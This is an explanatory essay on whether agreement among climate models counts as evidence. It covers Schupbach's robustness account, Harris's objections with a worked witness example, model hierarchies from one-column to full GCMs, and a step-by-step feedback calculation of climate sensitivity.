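In 2025, McLoone, Orzack and Sober raised a more basic challenge. Whether a set of assumptions implies a result is a matter of logic. In standard probability theory, a perfect reasoner already knows everything the assumptions imply, so discovering that a second model gives the same result could not change any probabilities. Lehtinen replies that real modellers are not perfect reasoners and can learn from a huge computer program's output because they don't know what it will be until they run the program. They directly learn how the core is connected to the result. This connection provides empirical support for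 a forecast only when observations support the core or another result that depends on the core.

### Parker and Lloyd answer different questions

Parker found that agreement among today's models does not show that an interesting forecast is likely to be true, while Lloyd holds that agreement can help confirm greenhouse models. These conclusions are compatible because Parker's is about a particular forecast, while Lloyd's is about a type of model and the cause it represents.

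Suppose, for example, that several election models predict that candidate A will win. If they are the same economic model with slightly different weights for recent growth, their agreement adds little. It adds more if one model relies on the economy, another on the candidates' popularity and a third on their policies, because candidate A is then ahead on each of the things that might decide the election. This kind of variety would help with Parker's question.

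Now suppose the forecasters want a model they can use again in later elections. A collection of rival explanations is less helpful here, because a win for A would not show which explanation was right. The forecasters need to know whether economic growth changes people's votes. They could look for direct evidence in surveys, and they could build several models and check them against past elections. Those models would all have to include growth as a cause, as Lloyd's models all include the greenhouse core.

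Strong evidence for a cause may not be enough to forecast an outcome. Forecasters might be sure that economic growth helps the governing party without knowing whether it adds one percentage point or three, and that difference could decide a close election. Similarly, scientists can be sure that greenhouse gases warm the climate and still be unsure whether the 2090s will be more than 2°C warmer than the 1890s under a particular emissions scenario.

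## Does agreement rule out rival explanations of a model result?

If modellers replace a doubtful ice component and still get the same forecast of warming, they have ruled out the old component as an explanation for that forecast. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach thinks agreement generally counts as evidence because it rules out rival explanations in this way. On Schupbach's account, a new source that agrees with earlier ones adds support for a hypothesis if it would have disagreed had a rival explanation been true.

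### Pollen and powdered rock

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw through a microscope that pollen grains in water kept moving. He ruled out currents and evaporation as the cause. The grains came from the plant *Clarkia pulchella* and were unusually large and cylindrical, so Brown suspected that their form was responsible, but pollen of other shapes from other plants moved too. So did powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, so the cause could not be peculiar to pollen or living matter. Over the following decades physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion persisted. In 1905 Albert Einstein explained the motion as the result of random collisions with molecules of the liquid, which are too small to see. Jean Perrin later cited the series of experiments as evidence for this explanation.

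Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), sets out five conditions under which one more result of this kind adds support:

1. Scientists have already obtained the result in one or more ways.
2. The hypothesis they favour would explain those results, but so would a rival.
3. The two explanations compete, either because they can't both be true or because one makes the other unnecessary.
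4. A new method would almost certainly give the result if the favoured hypothesis is true, and almost certainly not if the rival is true.
5. The new method gives the result.

Brown's experiment with minerals meets all five conditions. He had already seen pollen move in water. Collisions with molecules would explain this, and so would a vital force found only in living things. Both could be at work, but either would be enough, so someone who accepts one doesn't need the other. Collisions would also move a speck of rock, but a vital force would not, and Brown found that specks of rock moved too.

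These experiments were far from independent. Brown used the same liquid and much the same set-up for pollen and for rock, so a fault in the set-up could have spoiled both results. Schupbach argues that philosophers who define variety as statistical independence have missed what made the experiments useful. Two experiments can be useful together even if they are alike in nearly every respect, as long as they differ in the one that matters to the rival explanation. A tenth species of pollen would have added little after nine others, because hardly anyone would have expected it to stay still.

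A result can also fail this kind of test. Early electron microscope images of bacteria showed a bag-shaped membrane that biologists named the mesosome. It appeared only with some methods of preparing the sample, so biologists concluded that the preparation had created it.

### How much support does a defeated rival leave behind?

Suppose that after the pollen experiments a physicist gives molecular collisions a probability of 40%, a vital force 40%, and all other explanations together 20%. (For simplicity, only one of them can be true.) Collisions make it certain that rock will move, a vital force makes it impossible, and the other explanations give it a 50% chance. Once the rock has moved, the probability of collisions is

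0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

Schupbach measures how strongly a hypothesis h explains a finding e with the formula

[P(h if e) − P(h if not e)] / [P(h if e) + P(h if not e)],

which runs from −1 to 1. Collisions would have had a probability of 80% if the rock moved and 0% if it didn't, so their explanatory power over the movement is 0.8/0.8, or 1. By the same calculation, a vital force has an explanatory power of 1 over the rock staying still. This is what the fourth condition requires.

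The favoured hypothesis gains most when the result rules out a rival that had seemed likely. If the physicist had started with 70% for collisions and only 10% for a vital force, seeing the rock move would have raised collisions to 88%, a gain of 18 percentage points instead of 40. The result does not help rule out other explanations that also predict it. With the original starting probabilities, if the other explanations had made it certain that the rock would move, collisions would have risen only to 67%, and testing more minerals would not have raised that figure. In climate modelling, an error that all the models share is an explanation of this kind.

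Parker shows that the account works well for the thermometer record. Several research groups have estimated global temperature from local readings, and they agree that 2020 was more than 1°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. Sceptics proposed other reasons for the agreement: towns had grown up around the weather stations, the groups' corrections were biased, or the groups had manipulated the data. The Berkeley Earth project, started by people who shared some of these concerns, corrected the data differently and got very similar results. It also found no significant difference between the trends at well-sited and badly sited stations. Another project estimated land temperatures from air pressure, sea temperatures and other data, without using any thermometers on land, and found similar warming. Each of these results made the rival explanations much less plausible.

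### Winsberg's finer grids and other clouds

The philosopher Eric Winsberg applies the same reasoning to climate models in *Rebooting Robustness in Climate Science* (2018). He says that several lines of evidence add up whenever each one rules out a plausible alternative explanation, and that this also best explains why agreement among models is valuable. He returned to the subject in *What does robustness teach us in climate science* (2021).

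In an example from Winsberg's 2018 book, a climate model gives an equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) above 2°C. The real value may be above 2°C, or the model may give this result only because its grid boxes are so large. Modellers can halve the size of the boxes twice, running the model again each time. If ECS stays above 2°C, the coarse grid becomes a much less likely explanation. The formula for clouds could still be responsible, so they try a different one. Winsberg adds that scientists need judgement to decide how many cloud formulas are enough, since nobody can try them all.

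According to Lusk's review of Winsberg's *Philosophy and Climate Science*, Winsberg agrees with Parker that today's ensembles are not varied enough to rule out the important rivals to most hypotheses, and he relies on evidence from outside the models to fill the gap. He presents this as a way to reconcile Parker with Lloyd, but *Robustness of Climate Models* (2023) replies that their views need no reconciling because they address different questions.

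### Harris on what explains a model's output

Margherita Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that Schupbach's account cannot apply even to Winsberg's simple example. The argument starts from Harris's earlier point that a fact about the climate doesn't by itself explain a model's output. The hypothesis about molecules explains what Brown saw because molecules hit the pollen, but a real ECS above 2°C doesn't explain a model's output in this way.

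A person's weight explains the reading on bathroom scales only if the scales work. Harris says the hypothesis for two climate models therefore has to be that equilibrium climate sensitivity is above 2°C and that both models are adequate for determining whether it is.

Harris adds that the models must be adequate for a reason and not by luck. Suppose a model assumes that the liver breaks down a drug, when in fact the kidneys do, and it still predicts the right concentration in the blood. If nobody has reason to think that the choice of organ doesn't matter to the prediction, the success may be a fluke. The fact that the model gave a certain answer would then be no reason to believe that answer.

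For agreement to support the favoured hypothesis, there must also be a rival hypothesis that predicts disagreement. The only plausible one Harris can find is that the first model's result depends on its particular cloud formula, so a model with another formula would give a different result.

Harris then considers what a scientist might believe about two models whose cloud formulas contradict each other. The scientist might think that at most one of the models can be adequate, because the formulas are competing descriptions of the same clouds. The favoured hypothesis, that both are adequate, then has a probability of zero. Alternatively, the scientist might think that the difference between the formulas doesn't matter, so that the models are either both adequate or both inadequate. Harris argues that such a scientist must also expect both models to give the same result, which leaves no rival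 hypothesis that predicts disagreement. A scientist who is unsure whether the difference matters doesn't know which of these cases applies. Since Schupbach's conditions fail in both, Harris concludes that they fail for this scientist too.

### Two rooms of witnesses

Harris illustrates the argument with a murder investigation. In Room A, at most one person saw the murder, and the others can only guess or lie. The first two people questioned both name suspect 1. The investigator can't explain their agreement by supposing that both saw the murder.

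In Room B, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all promised to give the same answer whatever happened. After one person names suspect 1, the investigator learns nothing by asking the others.

Harris points out that agreement can still be good evidence in Room A, even though Schupbach's account does not cover that case. Suppose the investigator knows that exactly one of the people there is a witness. As more of them name suspect 1 without colluding, the witness is more likely to be among those who named that suspect. The investigator knows that most of the agreement is coincidence and doesn't need to explain why they all agree.

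In this example with invented numbers, four suspects are equally likely to be guilty, and each room has five people. Witnesses always name the guilty suspect. In Room A, exactly one person is a witness, and the other four each name a suspect at random. In Room B, there is a 50% chance that all five are witnesses, and otherwise they all repeat one name chosen at random. The percentages are the probability that suspect 1 is guilty. The last column is for an investigator who initially thinks the two rooms are equally likely.

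| People who have named suspect 1, with no dissent | In Room A | In Room B | Room unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 40% | 63% | 51% |
| 2 | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| 3 | 70% | 63% | 63% |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 63% |

After three answers in Room A, for example, there is a 60% chance that the investigator has already spoken to the witness, in which case suspect 1 is guilty. In the other 40% of cases, the chance that suspect 1 is guilty is still 25%, as it was at the start. The overall chance that suspect 1 is guilty is therefore 60% + 40% × 25%, or 70%.

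The reasoning in Room A, when applied to climate models, is close to the argument from likely adequacy that Parker examined, and it has the same weakness. The investigator knows that there is a witness in the room, but nobody knows whether an ensemble contains an adequate model. Harris accepts that this approach would require scientists to know what an adequate model might look like and how well the ensemble covers the possibilities. Two models could differ in many ways and still cover less of the important uncertainty than two otherwise similar models that represent clouds differently.

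### Does the objection work for someone who is unsure?

Harris says that climate scientists are often unsure whether the conflicting assumptions matter, and the argument is weakest in those cases. An investigator who doesn't know which room it is can consider two possible explanations for the first answer. One is that this is Room B, everyone in it is a witness, and suspect 1 is guilty. The other is that this is Room A, the first person was guessing, and the second person will name someone else. These explanations predict different second answers. If the second person also names suspect 1, the second explanation is false, the probability of the first rises from 25% to 40%, and the probability that suspect 1 is guilty rises from 51% to 61%.

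The same is true of an unsure climate scientist. They can give some probability to the hypothesis that ECS is above 2°C and both models are adequate, and some to the hypothesis that the first model's result depends on its cloud formula. These can't both be true, but rival hypotheses don't have to be compatible. Harris says elsewhere in the paper that the favoured hypothesis only needs a probability above zero, and this scientist gives it one. So Schupbach's account seems to apply to Winsberg's example, at least for someone who is undecided about clouds.

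However, further agreement soon stops helping the unsure investigator. As matching answers accumulate, it becomes nearly certain that this is Room B, where the answers were bound to agree whether or not anyone saw the murder, so the probability of guilt stays at about 63%. Likewise, trying more cloud formulas can persuade scientists that the choice of formula doesn't affect whether ECS comes out above 2°C, but they still won't know whether the models share some other error that affects it.

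It also seems unusual to believe that at most one of the models can be adequate. Dethier had already pointed out that Newton's physics and general relativity contradict each other but give almost identical answers to many questions. Two cloud formulas can't both be exactly right, but both may be good enough to show whether ECS is above 2°C, though it is less likely that both can show whether it is above 2.9°C. Dethier concedes that it is virtually impossible to say how much scientists gain by replacing one flawed treatment of clouds with another.

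Harris was more positive about a narrower use of Schupbach's account. Harris's doctoral thesis, *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (2021), concluded that the account may explain how agreement supports a robust theorem of Weisberg's kind, which holds only when other things are equal.

### Too many differences at once

The philosopher Ryan O'Loughlin made a milder criticism in 2021. As Harris summarises it, O'Loughlin accepts that modellers could in principle rule out rival explanations one at a time, as in Winsberg's example, but says real ensembles don't work like this. Models from different centres differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to say which explanation a second model's agreement has ruled out.

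Suppose one model has an ECS of 3°C, and replacing its cloud formula alone would lower this to 1.8°C. Another centre's model uses the new cloud formula but also treats sea ice differently, which adds 0.9°C, so its ECS is 2.7°C. The difference in sea ice keeps the second model above 2°C, so anyone comparing the two might wrongly conclude that a result above 2°C doesn't depend on the choice of cloud formula.

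Modellers could avoid the problem by changing one component at a time within a single model. CMIP was not designed for this, and the IPCC's maps show how many models agree, regardless of which ones. Parker therefore thinks that agreement within one generation of models is more like a vote than a process of elimination.

### Does the new result have to be almost certain?

In a forthcoming paper, Lehtinen objects to a different part of Schupbach's account, the fourth condition, which says that the favoured hypothesis must make the new result almost certain. Lehtinen argues that modellers could be this confident only if they already thought the assumption they were replacing was irrelevant, in which case they would learn almost nothing by replacing it. If they suspect that the cloud formula produces the warming, they can't be almost certain that the warming will survive a new formula.

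But Schupbach requires the result to be nearly certain only when assuming that the favoured hypothesis is true. In the rock example, collisions made movement certain, yet the physicist thought beforehand that the rock had only a 50% chance of moving. Lehtinen's objection is weak if the hypothesis says that both models are adequate, as Harris's version does. It is stronger if the hypothesis is just that greenhouse gases tend to cause warming, because this could be true even if some cloud formulas made the warming disappear from a model.

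Schupbach's condition is also stricter than necessary. Suppose collisions had given the rock only a 70% chance of moving and a vital force had given it 10%, with the other numbers unchanged. The rock's movement would still have raised the probability of collisions from 40% to 67%.

Lehtinen proposes two rules that do not require near-certainty. Modellers should become more confident that a result needs an assumption when they derive the result from a new combination that includes the assumption, and less confident when they derive the result without it.

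Lehtinen also describes a case where removing a cause from a model does not rule it out in the world. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing, neighbourhoods become racially segregated because people have a mild preference for neighbours of their own race. The model contains no racist city planning, so segregation can arise without it. But the model doesn't rule out that racist planning was also enough to segregate real cities.

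### When a new generation repairs the old one

Parker thinks Schupbach's account does fit the comparison between successive generations of climate models. In a new generation, modellers represent some processes more accurately, add processes that the old models left out, fix errors in the code, and sometimes use a finer grid. Before they run the new models, one possible explanation of the old projections is that these known faults distorted them. If so, the new models should give noticeably different projections. If the projections stay much the same, this explanation becomes less likely, and scientists have more reason to think the old projections were roughly right. How much more depends on how seriously they had taken the faults, and Parker notes that nobody quantifies this in practice.

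The models' shared ancestry makes CMIP5 a poor independent check on CMIP3, but it is useful here because modellers repair particular parts while keeping much of the old model, much as Brown changed the grains and kept the water. The comparison is still less controlled than Brown's, because each centre makes many changes at once and may retune its model afterwards.

The climate scientists who compared CMIP3 with CMIP5 drew on simpler models, theory and observed changes as well as the similar projections. They said this evidence strongly supported the claim that the climate will probably change more in this century than in the last. They thought this would hold even if the world cut its greenhouse gas emissions by about 90% by 2100.

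In CMIP6 the projections did change, and scientists first suspected the new "hot models". Many of these models also did badly against recent temperature trends, so scientists had another reason to doubt them besides their disagreement with earlier models. If scientists had rejected them only for that disagreement, agreement between generations would be worth very little, because any disagreement would have counted against the new models. CMIP6 also shows that a new generation can give different answers, so the similarity between CMIP3 and CMIP5 was not guaranteed.

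Comparing generations of climate models can only rule out faults that modellers have fixed. CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 all simulate a second belt of rain in the tropical Pacific that doesn't exist in reality. Their agreement suggests that the faults modellers fixed between generations did not cause the belt in the older models.

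## What does agreement between simple and complex models add?

Climate scientists can compare a GCM with models so simple that they lack most of its parts. If doubling carbon dioxide also causes warming on a simulated planet without continents, in a simulated column of air, and in a calculation on paper, the GCM's treatment of sea ice or mountains can't be the only reason for its warming. A set of models ranging from simple to detailed is a model hierarchy if scientists know how the models are related and can trace a result from one to another.

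### Held's case for simpler models

In *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005), the climate scientist Isaac Held argued that researchers were getting better at simulating the climate without understanding it much better. Each added detail makes a GCM more realistic, but also makes its behaviour harder to explain. Held compares climate science with molecular biology, where researchers learned about human cells by studying bacteria, fruit flies and mice. Because these organisms are related through evolution, much of what researchers find in the simple ones also applies to the more complicated ones. Climate scientists have no similar range of natural examples, since few other planets have atmospheres they can study and each is peculiar, so they have to build simple models themselves.

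Researchers also have to agree on which models to study. Biologists would have made much slower progress if each had studied a different insect. Held therefore calls for elegant models, by which he means models just elaborate enough to capture one source of complexity. Researchers are more willing to adopt a model that contains few arbitrary choices, and when many of them use the same one, they catch one another's mistakes.

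Held accepts that comparing GCMs shows which results are robust. But when GCMs disagree, the comparison rarely shows why, because nobody can easily turn one model into another. In an example from Held's paper, modellers simulated an idealised planet with a uniform surface and moist air but no clouds. They used three different formulas for rising moist air and got three different patterns of tropical rain. They changed nothing else, so the formulas must have caused the difference. Two full GCMs would have differed in dozens of other ways, which would have obscured the cause.

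Held thinks this kind of understanding would also help modellers improve GCMs. For example, modellers trying to remove the false rain belt in the tropical Pacific have relied partly on trial and error. If they knew which features of their formulas made the belt too strong, they could focus on those.

### Many directions in which a model can be simple

Jeevanjee, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2017), in *A perspective on climate model hierarchies*, point out that climate models can't all be placed in a single order from the simplest up to a GCM. One model might simulate individual clouds in a flat box of air that doesn't rotate. Another might simulate a whole rotating planet on a coarse grid, but with completely dry air. Each is more realistic than the other in some respects.

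Jeevanjee and colleagues instead describe a model by its position on several axes that each run from simple to realistic. The six main axes are the equations for the moving air, the planet's rotation, the ocean, the surface, convection (the rise of warm, often moist air) and radiation. The surface axis, for example, starts with a planet covered entirely by water, then adds idealised land, real continents and finally ice. Four or five positions on each axis give more than 5,000 combinations, though many would be pointless.

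This matters for agreement because two models that differ widely on these axes can have different weaknesses. Jeevanjee and colleagues cite research on "Snowball Earth", a state in which ice covers the whole planet. GCMs showed that clouds would warm such a planet significantly. A researcher then repeated the test in a model that directly simulates the air movements inside clouds. That model covers only a small area and has no realistic geography, but it gave the same result. An error in the GCMs' formulas for convection could not have caused both results.

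### Removing a mechanism, or isolating it

Scientists can test whether an effect needs a particular mechanism by switching to a simpler model in the hierarchy that lacks the mechanism and checking whether the effect persists. Jeevanjee and colleagues call this a mechanism-denial experiment.

The Arctic warms faster than the planet as a whole. When modellers simulate a planet with only ocean and no ice, its polar regions also warm more than the rest. Melting snow and ice, which uncover darker land and water that absorb more sunlight, are therefore one obvious explanation for the effect but aren't necessary for it. The IPCC's *The Earth's energy budget*, chapter 7 of the sixth assessment, attributes the extra polar warming in idealised models to changes in the heat that the atmosphere carries towards the poles. As the planet warms, the air near the equator gains more moisture than the air near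 the poles. Winds then carry more water vapour towards the poles, which releases heat when it condenses.

Ice loss contributes to warming in the real Arctic. The experiment shows only that polar regions would warm faster than average even without melting ice. A GCM that represents ice poorly could therefore correctly predict that the Arctic warms fastest but misestimate how much it warms.

Another experiment of this kind concerns the North Atlantic, where the surface temperature rises and falls over several decades. Many scientists thought that slow changes in the ocean's circulation drove these swings. In 2015 Amy Clement and colleagues replaced the moving ocean in their models with a still layer of water and found similar swings. They concluded that changes in circulation weren't needed to explain the swings, but other researchers dispute this. Two models can produce similar swings for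 different reasons, so finding the swings in the simpler model doesn't prove that they have the same cause in the real ocean.

In a mechanism-affirmation experiment, scientists test whether a mechanism is enough to produce an effect by looking for that effect in models with very different amounts of detail. Jeevanjee and colleagues cite research on a regular oscillation in the Southern Hemisphere's atmosphere outside the tropics. The researchers proposed that it comes from a two-way interaction between storms and temperature. Storms draw energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, but the heat they carry reduces that contrast. The oscillation looked much the same in a dry model, a simplified moist model and a full GCM, and it matched observations. The dry model has no clouds or rain, so errors in simulating them can't produce the oscillation there.

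Jeevanjee and colleagues suggest that when scientists say they understand part of the climate, they probably mean roughly that they have a simple model of the mechanism and have confirmed that the same mechanism works in more detailed models.

### From 1.2°C to 3.4°C

The warming from doubled carbon dioxide is a good example because each step needs only a few numbers. Doubling the gas reduces the heat that escapes to space. The IPCC puts the resulting imbalance, called the forcing, at 3.93 watts per square metre (W/m²) of the Earth's surface. The planet then warms until it loses that much more heat. If it loses an extra λ watts per square metre for each degree of warming, the eventual warming is

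ΔT = 3.93 / λ.

Suppose first that the surface and the air warm by the same amount and nothing else changes. Warmer objects emit more heat, and the IPCC estimates that λ is 3.22 in this case. The warming is then 3.93/3.22, or about 1.2°C.

A short calculation gives nearly the same value of λ. A surface at temperature T, in kelvins, emits σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸). Each extra degree therefore adds about 4σT³, which is 5.4 watts per square metre at the Earth's average temperature of 288 K (15°C). Because of the greenhouse effect, the heat that escapes to space is only about 60% of what the surface emits. If that share stays the same, λ is about 0.6 × 5.4, or 3.2, which is close to the IPCC's figure.

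The next steps add feedbacks, which are changes caused by warming that in turn increase or reduce it. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas. Warming also changes the lapse rate, the rate at which air cools with height. In the tropics the upper air warms more than the surface, so it sends more heat to space and cancels part of the vapour's effect. Together these two changes reduce λ by 1.30. Melting snow and ice reduce it by 0.35, and changes in clouds by 0.42.

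| What the calculation includes | λ, in W/m² per degree | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform warming only | 3.22 | 1.2°C |
| Water vapour and lapse rate as well | 3.22 − 1.30 = 1.92 | 2.0°C |
| Snow and ice as well | 1.92 − 0.35 = 1.57 | 2.5°C |
| Clouds as well | 1.57 − 0.42 = 1.15 | 3.4°C |

The IPCC also includes a tiny effect from vegetation and atmospheric chemistry, which leaves the answer at 3.4°C. Its best estimate of ECS is lower, at 3°C, because it also uses evidence from recorded warming and past climates.

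The feedbacks strengthen one another. Cloud feedback alone would raise the warming from 1.2 to 1.4°C, but adding it after the other feedbacks raises the warming from 2.5 to 3.4°C, because the extra warming it causes also melts more ice and adds more water vapour.

The calculation also shows why scientists are surer that warming will happen than how large it will be. The IPCC's very likely range for the cloud feedback is −0.10 (cooling) to 0.94 (warming). If the other numbers stay the same, the warming could be anywhere from 2.4 to 6.2°C. The upper end is far from the middle because λ is in the denominator, so the same change in λ has a larger effect when λ is small. When the IPCC allows for uncertainty in every step, this method gives a very likely range of 2.1 to 7.7°C.

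To keep the warming below 1°C, however, clouds would have to increase λ by about 2.4, more than twenty times the strongest cooling effect in the IPCC's range. Even then, clouds could not turn the warming into cooling, because a feedback is a response to warming and, in this formula, shrinks as the warming shrinks.

### Where the cloud number comes from

The IPCC estimated the effect of each main type of cloud change separately and added the results, rather than simply taking the cloud feedback from GCMs. In the table, a positive number means more warming.

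| Change as the planet warms | Feedback, in W/m² per degree | IPCC's confidence in the sign |
|---|---|---|
| High clouds rise | +0.22 | High |
| High tropical clouds cover less area | −0.15 | Low |
| Low clouds over subtropical oceans decrease | +0.20 | High |
| Clouds over land decrease | +0.08 | Low |
| Clouds over mid-latitude oceans decrease | +0.09 | Medium |
| Clouds outside the tropics become slightly more reflective | −0.03 | Medium |
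| Arctic clouds change | +0.01 | Low |
| Total | +0.42 | High |

The first row has support from several levels of the hierarchy. GCMs simulate the rise of high clouds, and so do many small-area models that simulate the air movements in clouds directly. A simple theory also explains it. The tops of these clouds tend to form at a nearly constant temperature, which occurs higher up in a warmer atmosphere. The clouds then emit about as much heat to space as before, even though the surface below is warmer. Satellites have detected the rise too, though not in every study.

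The second row has much less support. GCMs give different results for how the area of high tropical clouds affects the heat balance, largely because they use different formulas for convection. The small-area models can't resolve this difference, since their results depend on formulas for droplets, ice crystals and turbulence. The IPCC therefore relied mostly on satellite data, and this row contributes more than any other to the uncertainty in the total.

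### One column of air

Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald worked out the second step of the calculation in 1967 with a model that represented the average of the whole planet as a single column of air, without winds, seasons or continents. Manabe later shared a Nobel Prize, largely for this early work. Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy (2022), in *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium*, attribute the model's success to three features that no earlier model had combined.

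The first was convection. Sunlight mostly heats the ground, and the warm air rising from it prevents the lower atmosphere from cooling too steeply with height. Whenever the temperature fell by more than 6.5°C per kilometre of height, the model mixed the air to bring the drop back to that limit. This tied the surface temperature to that of the air above. The second feature was a detailed calculation of how water vapour, carbon dioxide and ozone absorb and emit radiation, based on laboratory measurements. The third was the assumption that relative humidity, the amount of vapour in the air as a share of the most it can hold, stays constant. Manabe and Wetherald's model therefore added vapour as the air warmed.

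With cloud cover fixed at its average, doubling carbon dioxide warmed the surface by a little over 2°C when water vapour could change, nearly twice as much as when it was held fixed. The IPCC's figures increase by a similar ratio, from 1.2 to 2.0°C.

Scientists can explain a disagreement between simple models by identifying and checking what one of them left out. In an earlier model, from 1963, Fritz Möller also kept relative humidity constant, but found that temperature was extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide. He had balanced the heat entering and leaving the surface without allowing for changes in convection. In reality, a warming surface quickly passes heat to the air above, so the balance that matters is the one at the top of the atmosphere.

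Scientists have since tested the assumption about humidity. Relative humidity changes little with warming in successive generations of GCMs, or in small-area models that simulate convection directly. Observations of recent trends and of the atmosphere after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo also support the assumption. The IPCC reports a water vapour feedback of 1.85 ± 0.32 W/m² per degree from satellite data, compared with an average of 1.77 in GCMs.

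In the column model, the stratosphere also cooled as the surface warmed, because extra carbon dioxide there sends more heat to space. Nobody had built this result into the model. Nearly every later simulation has shown the same pattern, and satellites and other instruments have measured it, though ozone loss caused part of the observed cooling. *Are General Circulation Models Obsolete?* (Balaji, Couvreux and colleagues, 2022) reports that later models that also carried heat from the equator to the poles confirmed the warming found in a single column.

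### A climate on paper

Some of this reasoning needs no computer. Jeevanjee (2018), in *The physics of climate change*, starts with the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 1,360 W/m². The planet reflects 30% of it. A sphere has four times the area of the disc that blocks the light, so the average heating is

1,360 × 0.7 / 4 ≈ 240 W/m².

An object that emits 240 W/m² has a temperature of 255 K, or −18°C. That is far colder than the Earth's surface, because most of the heat that reaches space comes from the air, not the ground. On average it comes from a height of about 5 km. Air cools with height by about 7°C per kilometre, so the surface should be 35°C warmer than the air at 5 km, or 290 K. The observed average is 288 K.

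In this picture, adding carbon dioxide raises the height from which heat escapes. At 255 K, cooling by 1°C reduces the heat emitted by about 3.8 W/m², so doubling carbon dioxide has the same effect as raising that height by roughly 150 metres. The air at the new height is about 1°C colder, so the whole column has to warm by about 1°C to restore the balance. This is close to the 1.2°C in the first row of the table.

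Jeevanjee notes that the paper model is much too stable. It loses about 3.5 W/m² for each degree of warming (Jeevanjee's rounded figure), compared with about 1 in a typical GCM. The paper model treats the atmosphere as a perfect emitter at one temperature and leaves out the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. The failure is useful because it shows that GCMs must contain something important that the paper model lacks, and the column model shows much of what is missing.

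### What simple models add to a vote among GCMs

When 35 GCMs agree on warming, a critic can suggest that they all contain the same coding error, or that modellers tuned them until they looked right. A calculation with four numbers has no code, grid or cloud formula to go wrong. A 10% chance of an error shared by every GCM limits the likelihood ratio to 10, however many of them agree. But suppose 8 of those 10 percentage points come from errors in code, grids or tuning, and a sound calculation on paper would have exposed them. If the calculation agrees with the GCMs, only the other 2% remains, and the limit rises to 50. (These numbers are invented, and the argument fails if the paper calculation has an error of its own in the same direction.)

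Simple models also help with a problem Margherita Harris raised about models that are right by luck. The feedback calculation explains why two GCMs' differing assumptions about clouds don't change the result, which agreement between the GCMs can't explain by itself. Any treatment of clouds that changes λ by less than about 2.4 still gives at least 1°C of warming, and all the treatments scientists consider plausible change it by much less.

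The hierarchy can similarly support the causal core that Elisabeth Lloyd described. The greenhouse equations in a GCM work alongside thousands of other assumptions, but in the column model a scientist can change the carbon dioxide, humidity or cloud cover separately and see what each contributes. Manabe tested the model's assumptions this way.

### How independent are the levels?

Simple and complex models have less in common than two GCMs do, but they are not independent. Manabe built the column model partly to test the radiation code for a planned GCM, and he and Wetherald published the first GCM study of doubled carbon dioxide in 1975. The same people worked on both models, using closely related code. The models' agreement is good evidence that adding winds and geography doesn't remove the warming. It is much weaker evidence that the radiation code was right. Support for that comes from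 laboratory measurements and later checks by others.

The column model had errors too. Without clouds it gave nearly 3°C, close to the IPCC's present best estimate. But Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy explain that the model left out the warming effects of melting ice and changing clouds, and that errors in its radiation calculation made up for these omissions. The match therefore makes the model look more accurate than it was.

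Some simple models take their numbers from complex ones. Jeevanjee's paper also includes a model of the ocean as two boxes of water, which gives an ECS of 3.6°C by dividing a forcing of 3.6 W/m² by a λ of 1. Both numbers come from GCMs, so the result can't confirm the GCMs' ECS, though the model is useful for showing why the ocean takes centuries to finish warming. The IPCC's numbers in the feedback calculation have the same problem to a lesser degree. The 3.22 figure is the average from CMIP6 models, and the water vapour figure also draws on GCMs. The rough hand calculation and the satellite data are the more independent checks on these two steps.

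Models at every level of complexity can also leave out the same process. Jeevanjee and colleagues mention that many GCMs lack ozone that responds to the climate, which probably affects how winds change with warming. Simpler models usually lack it as well. The formula for λ treats each feedback as constant, but the IPCC has high confidence that the feedbacks shift towards more warming as the planet gets hotter.

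### Simplifying doesn't always make the problem easier

Jeevanjee and colleagues report that uncertainty about ECS is just as large in simulations of planets covered by water, which suggests that the disagreement between models doesn't come from continents, sea ice or the details of ocean currents. The uncertainty also remains when modellers switch off the formulas for convection. In one very simple set-up, with a uniform sea surface and no rotation, researchers changed the climate sensitivity by a factor of two by changing only the size of the simulated area.

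These experiments suggest that land and ice are not the main sources of the disagreement. But nobody yet has a simple model of clouds that other researchers trust enough to use as a standard. In 2005 Held asked for an elegant model that included the effects of clouds on radiation, and in 2017 Jeevanjee and colleagues wrote that none seemed to exist. Scientists have a simple approximation that captures the most important behaviour of air mixing near the ground, but they lack one for convection and clouds.

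Researchers also risk studying a model's quirks. Jeevanjee and colleagues show four simulations of tropical rain from one American atmosphere model in a simplified setting. Small changes to the formulas produced strikingly different patterns. Explaining these patterns could take years, and the explanation might apply only to that model. Its makers later replaced it with a version that used a different convection formula.

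Jeevanjee and colleagues conclude that confidence in a projection requires robustness, an argument that the models are fit for the purpose, and an understanding of the mechanism. The false rain belt in the Pacific is robust across many GCMs, but observations show that the models are not fit for predicting where that rain falls. The column model is unfit for questions about regional rain, which Manabe and Wetherald did not use it to answer, but it is fit for testing whether carbon dioxide warms the planet on average, because that depends mostly on heat moving up and down. The core claim about warming meets all three requirements, but a precise value for ECS does not, because scientists only partly understand how clouds will respond.

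### Is a hierarchy the best use of effort?

Modelling centres have limited money and staff, and some scientists would rather spend them on other improvements. Katzav and Parker (2015), in *The future of climate modeling*, compare Held's proposal with two alternatives. Under the unified approach, countries would pool their resources to build a few models with grid boxes about 1 km across and test them on weather forecasts as well as climate. Under the pluralist approach, scientists would build models with more varied structures, perhaps including some based mainly on data. Katzav and Parker estimate the gains and costs relative to carrying on as before, and say this was not easy.

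| Approach | Understanding | Prediction | Assessing uncertainty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified | Hard to tell | Possibly large gains, but hard to tell beyond seasonal forecasts | Hard to tell | Very large increase |
| Hierarchy | Significant gains | Some gains | Some gains | Little change |
| Pluralist | Some gains | Some gains | Some gains | Increase |

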